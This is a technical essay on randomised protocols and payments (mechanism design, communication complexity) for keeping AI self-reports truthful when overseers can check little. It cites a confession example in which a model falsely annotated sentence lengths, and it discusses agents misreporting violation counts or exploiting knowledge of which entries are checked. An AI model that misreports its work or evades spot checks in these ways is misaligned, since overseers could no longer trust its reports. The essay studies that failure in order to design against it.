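# Can randomised protocols keep AI self-reports truthful with fewer bits of oversight?

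## What does it mean to keep an AI's report truthful on a small reading budget?

An AI self-report is a statement by an AI system about its own actions, knowledge, confidence or aims. Examples include a coding agent admitting that it skipped a test, a model putting its confidence in an answer at 70%, and an agent counting the errors in its own work. The overseer is the person, team or trusted program that reads the report and uses it to set a reward or make a decision. Overseers can read and check only a limited amount, and a system that knows this may gain by distorting its report. Two older fields are relevant to this problem. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules that give self-interested people a reason to reveal what they know. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how many bits parties must exchange to work something out together.

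Some developers already ask for self-reports in a fixed form. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to write a "confession" after the main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, judges whether it satisfied each one, and reports any uncertainties or judgement calls. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences even where the real length was different. It then admitted in the confession that it had not kept to the counts, which a reader could otherwise have discovered only by counting the words.

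Overseers rely on such statements because they increasingly lack the time to check directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. Running time is a poor measure of how much needs review, and the figure comes from one unusually heavy user. But the trend is consistent with Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026), which reports that human review is becoming the bottleneck in the software industry.

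### A log of a million actions

Suppose an agent has taken 2^20 (1,048,576) actions, all recorded in a log that it cannot alter. An overseer wants to know how many of these actions violated a certain rule. The overseer can pick any entry and correctly judge whether it is a violation, but each judgement takes, say, a minute of an expert's time.

An honest agent that knows the number of violations can report it in 21 bits. The count can be any whole number from 0 to 1,048,576, which makes 2^20 + 1 possibilities, one too many for 20 bits. But an overseer who wants to be certain of the count has to judge every entry, because any unjudged entry might be a violation. At a minute each, that takes about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work.

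Bits sent, bits read and entries judged are separate quantities. Bits sent are what the agent writes, bits read are the part of it that the overseer reads, and entries judged are the facts that the overseer checks independently of anything the agent wrote. Oversight bandwidth is the limit on bits read and entries judged.

| Arrangement | Bits sent | Bits read | Entries judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
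| Agent sends the count, overseer trusts it | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Agent sends the count, overseer judges the whole log | 21 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| Agent sends the count and a label for every entry, overseer reads the count and 100 labels and judges those 100 entries | 1,048,597 | 121 | 100 |

A spot check, as in the bottom row, spares the overseer almost all of the reading but makes the agent write about 50,000 times as much. That is usually a good trade because machine output costs far less than expert time, but a theorem about one of these quantities may not cover the others.

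The amount written and the amount read also differ in research on debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge inspects and put no limit on what the debaters write. In one of their constructions, the first debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the second either accepts them all or points to a single step as wrong. The judge reads the pointer and checks that step. For a computation of 2^20 elementary steps, the first debater writes about a million bits and the judge inspects 23. Their measure adds together the bits that the judge looks up in the debaters' messages and in the input itself. For the log, that total would hide a large difference in time, because reading a bit of the agent's message takes a fraction of a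 second, while a bit of the "input" is a verdict on an entry and takes a minute.

### Protocols and payments

A protocol is a fixed rule that settles who sends which message when, and what outcome follows. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, model it as a branching tree. At each fork, one party sends a 0 or a 1 based only on its private information and the messages so far. Each endpoint carries an outcome. The depth of the tree is the number of bits along its longest path. The communication complexity of a function f, written cc(f), is the smallest depth of any protocol with which honest parties can compute f. For the count of violations, cc(f) is exactly 21, because the count has 2^20 + 1 possible values and a tree of depth 20 has at most 2^20 endpoints.

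That definition assumes the parties are honest, but a self-interested agent follows the protocol only if it benefits from doing so. The designer's main tool for creating that incentive is the payment, meaning any reward or penalty that the protocol attaches to the reporter's messages. In an auction the payment is money; for an AI model it might be a training reward. In the standard model, a party's payoff is its value for the outcome plus any payment it receives, or minus any it makes. Keeping self-interested parties honest can take more bits than cc(f), and Fadel and Segal call the excess the communication cost of selfishness.

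In Fadel and Segal's model, the payment depends only on what the parties say. The overseer of the log can also judge an entry and base the payment on the finding, but Fadel and Segal's bounds do not count the effort this takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do count what the judge looks up, but their guarantees need a second AI with the opposite aim. Neither set of theorems settles the log problem by itself.

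### What counts as truthful

Theorists use several standards of truthfulness, and results that hold under one often fail under another.

A protocol is *ex post incentive compatible* if truth is each party's best choice even when it knows everyone else's information, provided the others follow the protocol. Let v be a party's true values for the possible outcomes, v′ any false version of them, w the information of the others, f the rule that picks the outcome and P the amount the party pays. Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, require that for every v, v′ and w

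v(f(v, w)) − P(v, w) ≥ v(f(v′, w)) − P(v′, w).

The left side is the payoff from telling the truth, and the right side is the payoff from lying. A sealed-bid auction meets the condition if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid then determines whether they win but not the price they pay, so they would have no reason to misstate their value even if they had seen the rival bids.

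Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, distinguishes this standard, with its proviso about the others, from dominant-strategy truthfulness, under which telling the truth must be the best choice however the others behave. The two standards differ when parties speak in turn. If Alice speaks first, Bob can plan to treat her well after one message and badly after another, in a pattern that no honest Bob would follow, and this plan may make lying the better choice for Alice.

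*Bayesian incentive compatible* is a weaker standard, which requires only that truth be best on average, given what the reporter believes about the others' information. Suppose the overseer secretly judges 1,000 entries of the log before the agent labels all of it, then fines the agent for each label that contradicts a judgment. If the fine is large enough, an agent that has no idea which entries were judged does best to label everything honestly. An agent that found out could lie about the rest without risking a fine, so the arrangement is not ex post incentive compatible.

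In a randomised protocol, the uncertainty comes from the protocol's own coin tosses. The protocol is *truthful in expectation* if telling the truth maximises the reporter's expected payoff over those tosses. Dobzinski and Ron's formal condition is the inequality above with an expected value on each side. In the log example, the agent first commits to a label for every entry. One entry is then drawn at random for the overseer to judge, and the agent receives a heavy fine if its label is wrong. The agent can't find out in advance which entry will be checked, because the draw happens after it commits. This standard assumes that the reporter cares only about its average payoff, so a reporter that likes risk might still lie.

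A *universally truthful* protocol makes truthful reporting the best choice for every outcome of the coin tosses, even if the reporter sees them first. The random draw from the log fails this test, since an agent that saw the draw would label that one entry honestly and the others however it liked. A second-price auction with a randomly chosen minimum price passes, because honest bidding is best whatever the minimum is. Qiu defines the dominant-strategy version similarly, as a random choice among deterministic protocols that are each truthful.

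### What randomness buys when everyone is honest

The equality problem is the classic demonstration that coin tosses can reduce communication. Two parties each hold an n-bit file and want to know whether the files are identical. They might be two auditors, each with a complete list of labels for the log.

Without randomness, two auditors checking whether their n-bit files are identical can do no better than have one send the other the whole file. If they exchanged the same messages when both held file x as when both held a different file y, they would also exchange those messages when one held x and the other held y, because each bit depends only on the sender's own file and the messages so far. They would then wrongly conclude that x and y are identical. Each of the 2^n possible files therefore needs its own sequence of messages for the case where both auditors hold it, and the answer "different"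 needs at least one more. Since n bits allow only 2^n sequences, the auditors need n + 1 bits, which is enough for one to send the file and the other to reply with the answer.

With randomness they can compare short fingerprints. The first auditor treats the bits of the file as the coefficients of a polynomial,

x(r) = x₀ + x₁r + x₂r² + … + xₙ₋₁rⁿ⁻¹,

and does all arithmetic modulo a prime q, which means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The auditor draws r at random from 0 to q − 1 and sends two numbers, r and x(r). The second auditor computes the same polynomial from the other file at the same r and compares. Identical files always match. If the files differ, the difference of the two polynomials is itself a polynomial, not identically zero and of degree at most n − 1. Such a polynomial has at most n − 1 roots modulo q, so the chance that r happens to be one of them, and hides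 the difference, is at most (n − 1)/q. A prime a little above n² keeps this chance below 1/n, and the two numbers together take roughly 4 log₂ n bits.

For the log, n is 2^20, and the prime 2^31 − 1 is large enough. The fingerprint is 62 bits long, compared with more than a million bits for the log, and the chance of missing a difference is less than 1 in 2,048 per comparison. Using the prime 2^61 − 1 instead adds 60 bits and lowers that chance to less than one in two trillion.

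The analysis so far leaves out incentives. If the second auditor earns a bonus whenever the lists agree, they can announce "identical" without computing anything, and the first auditor cannot tell. The error bound also requires r to be random and independent of both files. Someone who knew r beforehand could prepare a false list with the same fingerprint as the true one.

Another, more basic difficulty with the log is that the overseer has no second file. To compute the fingerprint of the correct labels, they would first have to judge all 1,048,576 entries. Fingerprints can reduce the number of bits sent and read to a few dozen, but they don't reduce the number of entries judged.

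### Lies and mistakes

A report can be false without being a lie. Suppose 340 entries in the log are violations, but the agent misunderstands the rule and thinks 40 of them are permitted actions. If it reports 300, it is telling the truth as far as it knows. None of the protocols above would have changed that number, because all the definitions of truthfulness compare the payoff from reporting what the agent knows with the payoff from reporting something else. Another agent might know that the number is 340 and report 300 to look better. It would send the same 21 bits, and an overseer who judged one of the 40 entries and found a violation could not tell from that alone which kind of agent had written the report.

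Barak and colleagues found that models fail to confess honestly more often when their misbehaviour came from confusion than when it was intentional. They suggest that a model that knowingly gamed a test can show how it did so, which makes its admission easy for a judge to verify, while a model that misread the task has no such evidence to offer. This explanation seems plausible as far as it goes.

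An agent that can tell it is unsure about 40 entries can report that, and the confession format has a place for it. A payment rule may also give the agent a reason to recheck doubtful entries before it answers. Training on many such penalties might even teach a system to recognise violations it used to miss, but the penalties would then have changed what it can detect as well as what it discloses. If the agent has no sign that it has misread the rule, the overseer will find the 40 missing violations only by judging entries.

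## How many extra bits does self-interest cost without randomness?

A payment can make telling the truth more profitable than lying, but calculating the right payment may require information held by different parties who would not otherwise have had to share it. This section covers deterministic protocols that are ex post incentive compatible. Making such a protocol truthful takes one extra bit for some problems and exponentially many for others.

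### One object, two people

Fadel and Segal begin with the problem of giving an object to whichever of two people values it more. Alice's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Bob's is any number from 0 to 5. If both are honest, Alice sends her value in 2 bits and Bob replies "yours" or "mine" in 1 bit. No shorter protocol works, even for honest people.

Now suppose that each of them wants the object. Bob's self-interest is easy to handle. If he takes the object, he pays the value Alice announced, so he wants it only when his own value is higher.

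The problem is that no price keeps Alice truthful in every case. If Bob's value is 0.5, she wins whatever she reports, so the price must be the same for all four reports, or she would choose the report with the lowest price. Bob sends the same one-bit message, "yours", when his value is 3.5 and she has reported 4, so the price must be the same then too. Alice therefore faces a single price p, whatever Bob's value is. If p is 2.5 or less, an Alice with value 3 will report 4 when Bob's value is 3.5, and she will get an object that should have gone to him. If p is more than 2.5, an Alice with value 2 will report 1 when Bob's value is 1.5, to avoid buying at a loss.

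In the only other 3-bit protocol, Alice first says whether her value is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob then says whether that determines the winner. If it does, he announces the winner, and if not, Alice does. This protocol can't set Bob's price correctly. If his value is 3 and Alice says "low", he gets the object immediately and pays the same price whether her value is 1 or 2. To keep him truthful, the price would have to be 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

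In this example, truthfulness requires exactly one extra bit, for a total of 4. The extra bit lets Bob answer "mine", "yours at price 1" or "yours at price 3", with ties going to Alice. When Alice wins, he quotes price 1 if his value is at most 2 and price 3 otherwise. If his value is 1.5, Alice gains by winning at price 1 if her value is at least 2, but gains nothing by exaggerating if her value is 1. If his value is 3.5, Alice gains by winning at price 3 only if her value is 4.

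The same reasoning applies to any ex post incentive compatible protocol. Once the others' information is fixed, each party in effect faces one price for each outcome. That price can depend on what the others know but not on anything the party itself says, because two reports that lead to the same outcome must have the same price. The protocol needs the extra bits only to find the price. Hiding messages from the parties doesn't help, because telling the truth must already be best for a party that knows everything. Under the Bayesian standard, hiding messages can matter a great deal.

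### Announcing a whole strategy

Write cc_IC(f) for the fewest bits with which a protocol can compute f together with payments that make it ex post incentive compatible. Fadel and Segal prove that

cc_IC(f) ≤ 2^cc(f) − 1

for every f that some payments would make truthful if all parties revealed everything they knew. Some rules fail that condition. No payments can make people truthful, for instance, if the object goes to whoever values it least.

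The proof starts from the shortest honest protocol, a tree of depth c = cc(f). Such a tree has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(c−1) = 2^c − 1 forks. Each party writes down a plan stating the bit it would send at every fork where it might have to move, instead of playing through the tree. The plans take one bit per fork, so at most 2^c − 1 bits in total. Anyone can then follow the plans through the tree to find the outcome.

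The payments come from the full-disclosure rule, P, which the theorem assumes exists. For each plan, the designer picks as a stand-in one set of private values that would lead an honest party to write that plan. Everyone then pays what P would charge if the stand-ins were the true values.

To see that this works, suppose Alice's true values differ from her stand-in's but lead to the same plan. Both sets of values then lead to the same outcome whatever the others do, so P charges her the same amount for either. Writing a false plan has the same effect as claiming another stand-in's values under full disclosure, which P already makes unprofitable. A large fine deters plans that no honest party would write.

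For the single object, the honest tree has depth 3, so the bound is 7 bits. But Alice needs only four of her possible plans, and Bob needs five, one for each threshold at which he might start letting her have the object. Naming a plan for each of them takes 2 + 3 = 5 bits, the figure Fadel and Segal give. The 4-bit protocol above shows that even this shorter version can use more bits than necessary.

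For an honest protocol of 21 bits, the bound is 2,097,151 bits. The largest gap Fadel and Segal found for this standard of truthfulness was one extra bit, and they left open whether a large gap was possible.

### From one bit to exponentially many

*Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2008) showed the first larger gap. For some rules, n parties can compute the outcome with x bits but need about n·x bits to compute both the outcome and the prices. The proof covers parties who either win or lose, and it assumes that losers pay nothing.

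They also found that two textbook problems have a small overhead. In a single-item auction, the parties can find the highest bidder, set that bidder aside, find the next highest and have that person state their value. This takes at most three times as many bits as would be needed if everyone were honest. The other problem is deciding whether to build a bridge, which should be built if the users' benefits add up to at least its cost. If it is built, each user pays the cost minus the others' benefits. With two users, the two bills can reveal both private values. If each value is 20 bits long, reaching the decision takes at most 21 bits, but for one choice of the building cost, working out both the decision and the bills takes at least 39 bits.

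Babaioff and colleagues warned that a gap larger than a factor of n might be hard to prove. Dobzinski and Ron proved an exponential gap, and so did Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021) in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*. The two groups worked independently and posted their papers on the same day, 29 December 2020. Neither result needs the assumption that losers pay nothing.

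#### Too many possible prices

In Dobzinski and Ron's first construction, Alice holds a number r between 0 and 2^(k+1) − 1. There are 2^k + 1 possible outcomes, each worth far more to her than the one before, while Bob is indifferent between them. Bob privately knows how the whole numbers from 0 to 2^(k+1) − 1 are divided into 2^k + 1 consecutive blocks, one for each outcome. The rule rounds r down and picks the outcome whose block contains the rounded number. If both are honest, Alice sends the rounded number in k + 1 bits and Bob replies with the outcome in another k + 1.

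Alice's value for an outcome is r times a fixed weight. Since a higher r never leads to a lower outcome, truthful payments exist, and a formula due to the economist Roger Myerson gives them. If w(z) is the weight of the outcome she would get with the number z, she pays

P(r) = r·w(r) − ∫₀ʳ w(z) dz.

Each time a rising r would move her to a better outcome, she pays the gain in weight multiplied by the value of r at which the move happens. Her total payment for the top outcome therefore depends on every cut in Bob's division.

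The smallest case, k = 1, has three outcomes with weights 0, 80 and 6,560. The numbers run from 0 to 3, and Bob can divide them in three ways. An Alice with r = 3 gets the top outcome every time, but the price is different for each division:

| Bob's division | Price of the top outcome |
| --- | --- |
| {0, 1}, {2}, {3} | 19,600 |
| {0}, {1, 2}, {3} | 19,520 |
| {0}, {1}, {2, 3} | 13,040 |

For larger k, Dobzinski and Ron make the weights grow so fast that every division gives a different price. The number of divisions is the number of ways to choose 2^k cuts from 2^(k+1) − 1 places, which exceeds 2^(2^k) once k is at least 2. Identifying one price therefore takes more than 2^k bits.

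Any truthful payment rule differs from Myerson's only by an amount that Alice's report cannot affect. A second run of the protocol, with r set to 0, reveals that amount, so two runs are enough to compute Myerson's price. A single run must therefore take at least half the bits needed to compute that price, which is 2^(k−1) bits, whichever truthful payment rule it uses. For k = 20, a protocol for honest parties needs at most 42 bits, while a truthful protocol needs at least 524,288.

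Rubinstein and colleagues use a similar idea, in which Bob holds a string of n bits and the outcomes are numbered from 1 to n + 1. Alice's private information includes a position i, and she can accept only outcome i or outcome i + 1. Her payoffs force the gap between the prices of these two outcomes to be about 2^i if Bob's bit at position i is 1, and about 0 if it is 0. The gaps from the first outcome to the last add up to Bob's entire string, read as a binary number. Honest parties need only about log n bits, but the payments must distinguish 2^n cases.

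#### A short price that nobody knows

Dobzinski and Ron's second construction avoids the huge numbers by adding a third party. It can be set in the log of k = 2^20 actions, whose entries are numbered from 0. Two auditors, Bob and Charlie, have each flagged some of the entries. Alice holds a number r between 0 and k − 1, whose whole part is the number of an entry. The outcome is that entry's number, plus one if both auditors flagged it. Outcome a is worth r·a to Alice, and the auditors are indifferent between outcomes. Honest parties need 22 bits in total, 20 to name the entry and one from each auditor.

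Alice's payment is much harder to find. Suppose first that the auditors have no flags in common. As r rises, her outcome goes up by one at r = 1, again at r = 2, and so on. She pays 1 for the first step, 2 for the second and j for the j-th, so outcome j costs j(j + 1)/2. Each earlier entry that both auditors flagged brings one of these steps forward by one and takes 1 off the price. If they share t flags before entry j, and did not both flag entry j itself, the price is

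j(j + 1)/2 − t.

To charge Alice correctly, the parties have to count the flags the auditors share. Even finding out whether they share any, which is the disjointness problem, takes many bits. The argument is like the one for comparing two files. Suppose Charlie flagged exactly the entries that Bob did not, so they share none, and suppose two such cases, where Bob has different lists x and y, produced the same messages. Those messages would also appear when Bob has x and Charlie has the opposite of y, and when Bob has y and Charlie has the opposite of x. The auditors share a flag in at least one of these last two cases, so the answer there would be wrong. Every possible list therefore needs its own sequence of messages, which takes about as many bits as there are entries.

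Halving this figure, again to allow for two runs, leaves more than 524,000 bits for a truthful protocol, compared with 22 for an honest one. The price itself would fit in about 40 bits. The expense lies in finding it, because neither auditor knows it alone. (A randomised payment that is right only on average is far cheaper to find, as the next section explains.)

Dobzinski and Ron admit that these rules are contrived, but they show that the gap isn't limited to such rules. In their auction of m identical items, honest bidders can find the best division with about log m bits, while any truthful protocol that finds it needs on the order of m bits. However, they build the bidders' valuations from the prices in their first construction, so the auction needs the same enormous numbers.

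### What keeps the cost down

With two parties, the overhead is large only if the payoffs are extremely precise. Fadel and Segal show that if every payoff is a multiple of 2^(−g) between 0 and 1, and so can be written in g bits, the overhead is at most 2(g + 1) bits. The parties first run the honest protocol, which tells them both the outcome. Alice's payment depends only on the outcome and Bob's information, so Bob can calculate and announce it, and Alice can do the same for him. Neither gains by misstating the other's payment. If the payment for one reference outcome is set to zero, the payment for every other outcome lies between −1 and 1 and can be stated in g + 1 bits.

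With 32-bit payoffs, this comes to at most 66 extra bits, however complicated the rule. Dobzinski and Ron's first construction exceeds this limit only because its weights are so large. For k = 20, Alice's largest weight is about 1.7 billion bits long.

The second construction avoids it because there are three parties, so no single party can announce Alice's bill. Its payoffs are at most k², or about 2^40 for the log, and about 60 bits of precision per payoff are enough for the argument to hold.

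In a 2005 version of their paper, Fadel and Segal also relax the requirement that lying never benefit a party, and allow gains of up to ε. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, two parties then need at most 2⌈log₂(1/ε) + 1⌉ extra bits, which is 22 for ε = 0.001. This tolerance seems reasonable for an AI system, since training is noisy and a thousandth of the reward range would probably have little effect on what the system learns.

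If a rule always picks the outcome with the highest total value, self-interest adds at most g bits per party, however many parties there are. Each party can report its own value for that outcome in g bits and receive the sum of what the others report. Everyone's payoff is then the total value, so nobody wants a different outcome. Babaioff and colleagues object that the scheme is often impractical because it pays the participants. This matters less if the parties receive a training reward instead of money. The rule with the two auditors doesn't qualify, because Alice always prefers a higher outcome and nobody else minds.

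The number of extra bits also depends on how many outcomes the rule has. When each party has one private number and either wins or loses, Dobzinski and Ron show that a truthful protocol needs at most on the order of n·cc(f)² bits, where n is the number of parties and cc(f) is the number of bits needed if they are honest. More generally, when the rule fixes the payments up to a constant, the number of bits needed is at most polynomial in n, cc(f) and the number of outcomes. An exponential gap of this kind therefore requires a rule with very many outcomes, and a decision to approve or reject an agent's work has only two.

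In the plain log problem, with one agent and an overseer who knows nothing about the entries, the overhead is zero, but only because payments cannot do anything useful. No one else has information that could affect the agent's payment, so the overseer can only publish a list of payments, one for each possible count. An agent that wants to look good will pick whichever count leaves it best off, regardless of what it did. At best, the list can make the agent indifferent between all the counts. To tie the payment to the truth, the overseer needs information from somewhere else, such as entries they have judged.

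Fadel and Segal's exponential upper bound also assumes that each party's payoff depends only on its own information. They use the sale of a used car to show that the bound can fail without this assumption. The owner knows what the car is worth to them, a number with g bits of precision. The car is worth slightly more than that to the buyer if the buyer is a mechanic, and slightly less otherwise. Honest parties need 1 bit, which the buyer uses to say whether they are a mechanic. To keep the buyer truthful, the price must be almost exactly the owner's value, and conveying that takes at least g − 1 bits. Because g can be arbitrarily large, no function of the number of bits honest parties need can bound the number needed to keep the buyer truthful.

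The same happens if we count the average number of bits instead of the worst case. Suppose two people have values for an object that are independent, uniformly random and g bits long. They can announce their values one binary digit at a time, starting with the most significant, and stop as soon as the digits differ. Each round ends the process with probability one half, so they need at most 4 bits on average, however large g is. But to keep the winner truthful, the price must nearly match the loser's value, and the parties usually stop long before revealing that value. Fadel and Segal prove that any ex post incentive compatible protocol needs more than (g − 2)/64 bits on average. This bound grows without limit as g increases, but it passes 4 bits only when g exceeds 258.

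### If the others may not follow the protocol

All these results assume that everyone else follows the protocol. Dominant-strategy truthfulness drops that assumption, and it can cost exponentially more again.

Rubinstein and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a second-price auction in which Alice bids first and Bob hears her bid. Suppose Bob plans to bid 9 if she bids 8, and 1 otherwise. If Alice values the object at 8, she loses it by bidding truthfully but wins it at a price of 1 by bidding 9. Bob gains nothing from this plan, but under this stricter standard the protocol must make truthful bidding Alice's best choice even against it.

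The main example has two collections of m items each. In each collection, Alice values one particular half of the items at 4, the other half at 1, and any other selection of that size at 0. For every way of splitting a collection into equal halves, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The rule splits each collection into the two halves that Alice values, gives Bob the one he values at 5, and gives Alice the other.

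An ex post protocol needs only on the order of m bits and no payments. Alice names a split for each collection, without saying which half she prefers, and Bob picks his halves. But Bob could plan to punish honesty. If Alice names both splits truthfully, he leaves her the worse half each time, for a total of 2. If she names a false split for the second collection, he leaves her the better half of the first, worth 4. To rule out such plans, a dominant-strategy protocol has to make Bob commit to his choices before he learns much about her splits, and with 20 items there are 92,378 ways to split each collection. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that any deterministic dominant-strategy protocol for a slightly extended version of this problem needs on the order of 2^m bits, up to smaller factors, whatever payments it uses.

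Qiu shows that a gap remains in more ordinary auctions, even when the allocation only needs to be approximately optimal. The result covers bidders with "gross substitutes" valuations, for whom a rise in the price of one item never reduces demand for the others. For these bidders, an ex post protocol can find the best allocation of m items with a number of bits polynomial in m. If a deterministic dominant-strategy protocol of polynomial length never pays bidders or leaves them worse off for taking part, it can miss the best total value by a factor that grows at least as fast as (m/log m)^(1/7).

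Whether an overseer needs the stricter standard depends on who else takes part. A trusted program that follows fixed rules won't punish another party for honesty, but a second AI system might.

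## When does randomising the reward remove that cost?

The constructions above need many bits because a deterministic protocol has to find the exact price. If the reporter cares only about its average payoff, a random payment with the correct average is enough, and producing one can take very few bits. Dobzinski and Ron prove that randomising the payment closes the exponential gap for a large class of rules. With n parties, a protocol that is truthful in expectation needs at most (n + 1)·cc(f) bits.

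### A price that is right on average

When each party's private information is a single number, payments that keep Alice truthful exist if and only if a higher report never gets her an outcome of lower weight. Myerson's formula then sets her price at r·w(r) − ∫₀ʳ w(z) dz, where w(r) is the weight of the outcome she gets by reporting r. The first term is what she says the outcome is worth to her. The second is a rebate, which is harder to determine because it depends on what she would have received at every lower report.

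One random point is enough to estimate the rebate without bias. Someone draws z uniformly between 0 and r, finds w(z), and uses r·w(z) as the rebate. The expected rebate is r times the average of w between 0 and r, which equals the integral of w over that range.

Suppose Alice gets an object if she reports at least 3, a threshold set by the other parties' information, and her true value is 5. The area under w from 0 to 5 is 2, because w is 0 below 3 and 1 from 3 to 5, so her exact price is 5 − 2 = 3. In the random version, someone draws z uniformly between 0 and 5 and checks whether a report of z would have won. With probability 3/5, z is below 3 and would have lost, so she gets no rebate and pays 5. Otherwise she gets a rebate of 5 and pays nothing. Her average payment is 3, with variance 5² × 3/5 × 2/5 = 6.

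Exaggerating does not change the average:

| Alice's report | Payment if z is below 3 | Chance of that | Average payment | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3/5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 3/10 | 3 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 3/100 | 3 | 291 |

If her value were only 2, any winning report would cost her 3 on average, so she would do better to tell the truth and lose.

Dobzinski and Ron have another party draw z after Alice has sent her messages. If Alice drew z herself, she could claim to have drawn 4.9 and pay nothing. If she saw the draw before reporting, she could choose her report to avoid paying. Suppose she learns that z will be 40% of whatever number she reports. If she reports 5, z is 2 and she pays 5, but if she reports 8, z is 3.2 and she gets the object free.

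This example shows the method but not the exponential saving, because Alice can only win or lose, and under such rules even the exact price can be found with polynomially many bits.

### From one price to a whole protocol

To turn the estimate into a protocol, the parties first run the honest protocol once to get the outcome. Their messages might not reveal Alice's exact number, which could have far more digits than the protocol has bits. So the parties agree in advance on a stand-in r* for every possible sequence of messages, chosen so that Alice would have sent her part of the sequence if r* were her number. Her true number and the stand-in lead to the same outcome, so they have the same truthful price.

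Next, another party draws z between 0 and r*. The parties run the protocol again, with someone else sending the messages Alice would have sent if her number had been z. Alice then pays r* times the difference between what she received in the first run and what she would have received in the second. The protocol runs n + 1 times, once for the outcome and once for each party's payment.

The smallest case of Dobzinski and Ron's first construction shows where the saving comes from. It has three outcomes, with weights 0, 80 and 6,560, and an Alice with r = 3 always gets the top one. Her exact price takes a different value for each of Bob's three divisions. Her random payment is always 19,680, 19,440 or 0, whichever division Bob holds, and only the chances differ:

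| Bob's division | Chance of 19,680 | Chance of 19,440 | Chance of 0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {0, 1}, {2}, {3} | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 19,600 |
| {0}, {1, 2}, {3} | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 19,520 |
| {0}, {1}, {2, 3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13,040 |

Bob draws z privately and announces the outcome it would have produced, which takes 21 bits when k = 20. Everyone can look up that outcome's weight in a public table, so he doesn't need to send it, however long the number is. Adding the 42 bits of the honest protocol gives 63 bits, compared with at least 524,288 for a deterministic protocol.

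Dobzinski and Ron extend the theorem to parties who have a separate value for each outcome. One condition that suffices is that the set of possible valuations is *scalable*: if v is possible, so is t·v for every t between 0 and 1. With the others' information held fixed, the price is then

P(v) = v(f(v)) − ∫₀¹ v(f(t·v)) dt,

and the parties can estimate the integral by drawing one t and rerunning the protocol with the scaled-down valuation. The same bound holds for *convex* sets, in which any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. Subtracting one fixed valuation from all the others makes a convex set scalable, and shifts the price of each outcome by a known amount.

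The construction by Rubinstein and colleagues falls outside these conditions because Alice's possible valuations form a finite list, but sampling still works. Alice stays truthful at outcome i if she is paid the sum of 2^j over every position j from i to n where Bob's bit is 1. Bob can instead draw one position j from i to n at random and announce it with its bit. If the bit is 1, Alice receives 2^j times the number of positions in that range. This takes about log n extra bits, while an exact payment takes on the order of n.

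### The count that nobody makes

With two auditors, Alice's reward depends on how many log entries both have flagged, which neither auditor knows. The randomised version again needs to check only one more log entry. Bob draws a point below Alice's number and announces the corresponding entry in 20 bits, and each auditor uses 1 bit to say whether they flagged it. Including the first run, the total is 44 bits, compared with more than 524,000 to calculate the reward exactly.

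Nobody learns the number of shared flags in the process. Suppose Alice's number is 1,000,000 and the auditors did not both flag that entry. Her exact price is about 500 billion minus the number of shared flags, which is at most a million. Her random payment has a standard deviation of about 289 billion, so an observer can learn almost nothing about the flags from it.

The count itself still takes many bits when the protocol is randomised. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) uses a known lower bound for a closely related problem. Each of n parties holds a set of items from z possible items, and the parties must determine whether some item is in every set or no two sets overlap. Even a protocol that need only be correct with probability 2/3 requires on the order of z/n bits. For two auditors and a log of 2^20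 entries, this means a number of bits proportional to the length of the log.

Truthfulness in expectation depends on the average payment, and the parties can produce a payment with the right average without anyone knowing what that average is. The saving therefore comes from avoiding the hard problem, whereas in the equality problem random fingerprints reveal whether two files match.

### Payments from a single run

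In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) get both the outcome and the payments from one run. They credit the version with n + 1 runs to a 2004 paper by Archer and colleagues. They also describe Segal's two-run version, in which the second run estimates the payment of one randomly chosen party and scales it up.

With probability μ, the single-run method replaces a party's report with a random lower number. Otherwise, it uses the report unchanged. Each party pays the reported value of what it receives. A party whose report was lowered also gets a rebate, scaled up by 1/μ because it is paid only with probability μ.

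Lowering some reports changes how likely each report is to win, so the rebate has to match this altered rule instead of the original one. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins solve this by repeating the lottery. Each time the protocol draws a lower number, it has a probability μ of drawing a still lower one, and otherwise it stops.

In the threshold example with μ = 0.1, Alice reports 5 and has a 90% chance of getting the object and paying 5. She has about a 3.7% chance of getting it and receiving 45, and about a 6.3% chance of not getting it and paying nothing. The variance of her payment is about 89, compared with 6 for the two-run method. She also sometimes loses an object that the original rule would have given her, which never happens under Dobzinski and Ron's method.

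A smaller μ makes wrong outcomes rarer but rebates larger. With n parties, the outcome differs from the original with probability at most nμ. A rebate can leave a party with a net gain of up to 1/μ − 1 times its reported value for what it received. Wilkens and Sivan show in *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) that this trade-off is the best possible by several measures of performance and risk.

The method is most useful when a second run is impossible. A website that sells advertising by the click shows advertisements to learn which ones attract clicks. To calculate an advertiser's exact payment, it would need to know how many clicks the advertiser would have received after a lower bid. It has no record of this because visitors would have seen other advertisements. Over T rounds, any deterministic truthful mechanism of this kind can lose value on the order of T^(2/3), relative to always showing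 the best advertisement. The randomised mechanism loses on the order of √T. For a million rounds, these losses are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Risk, caps and trusted coins

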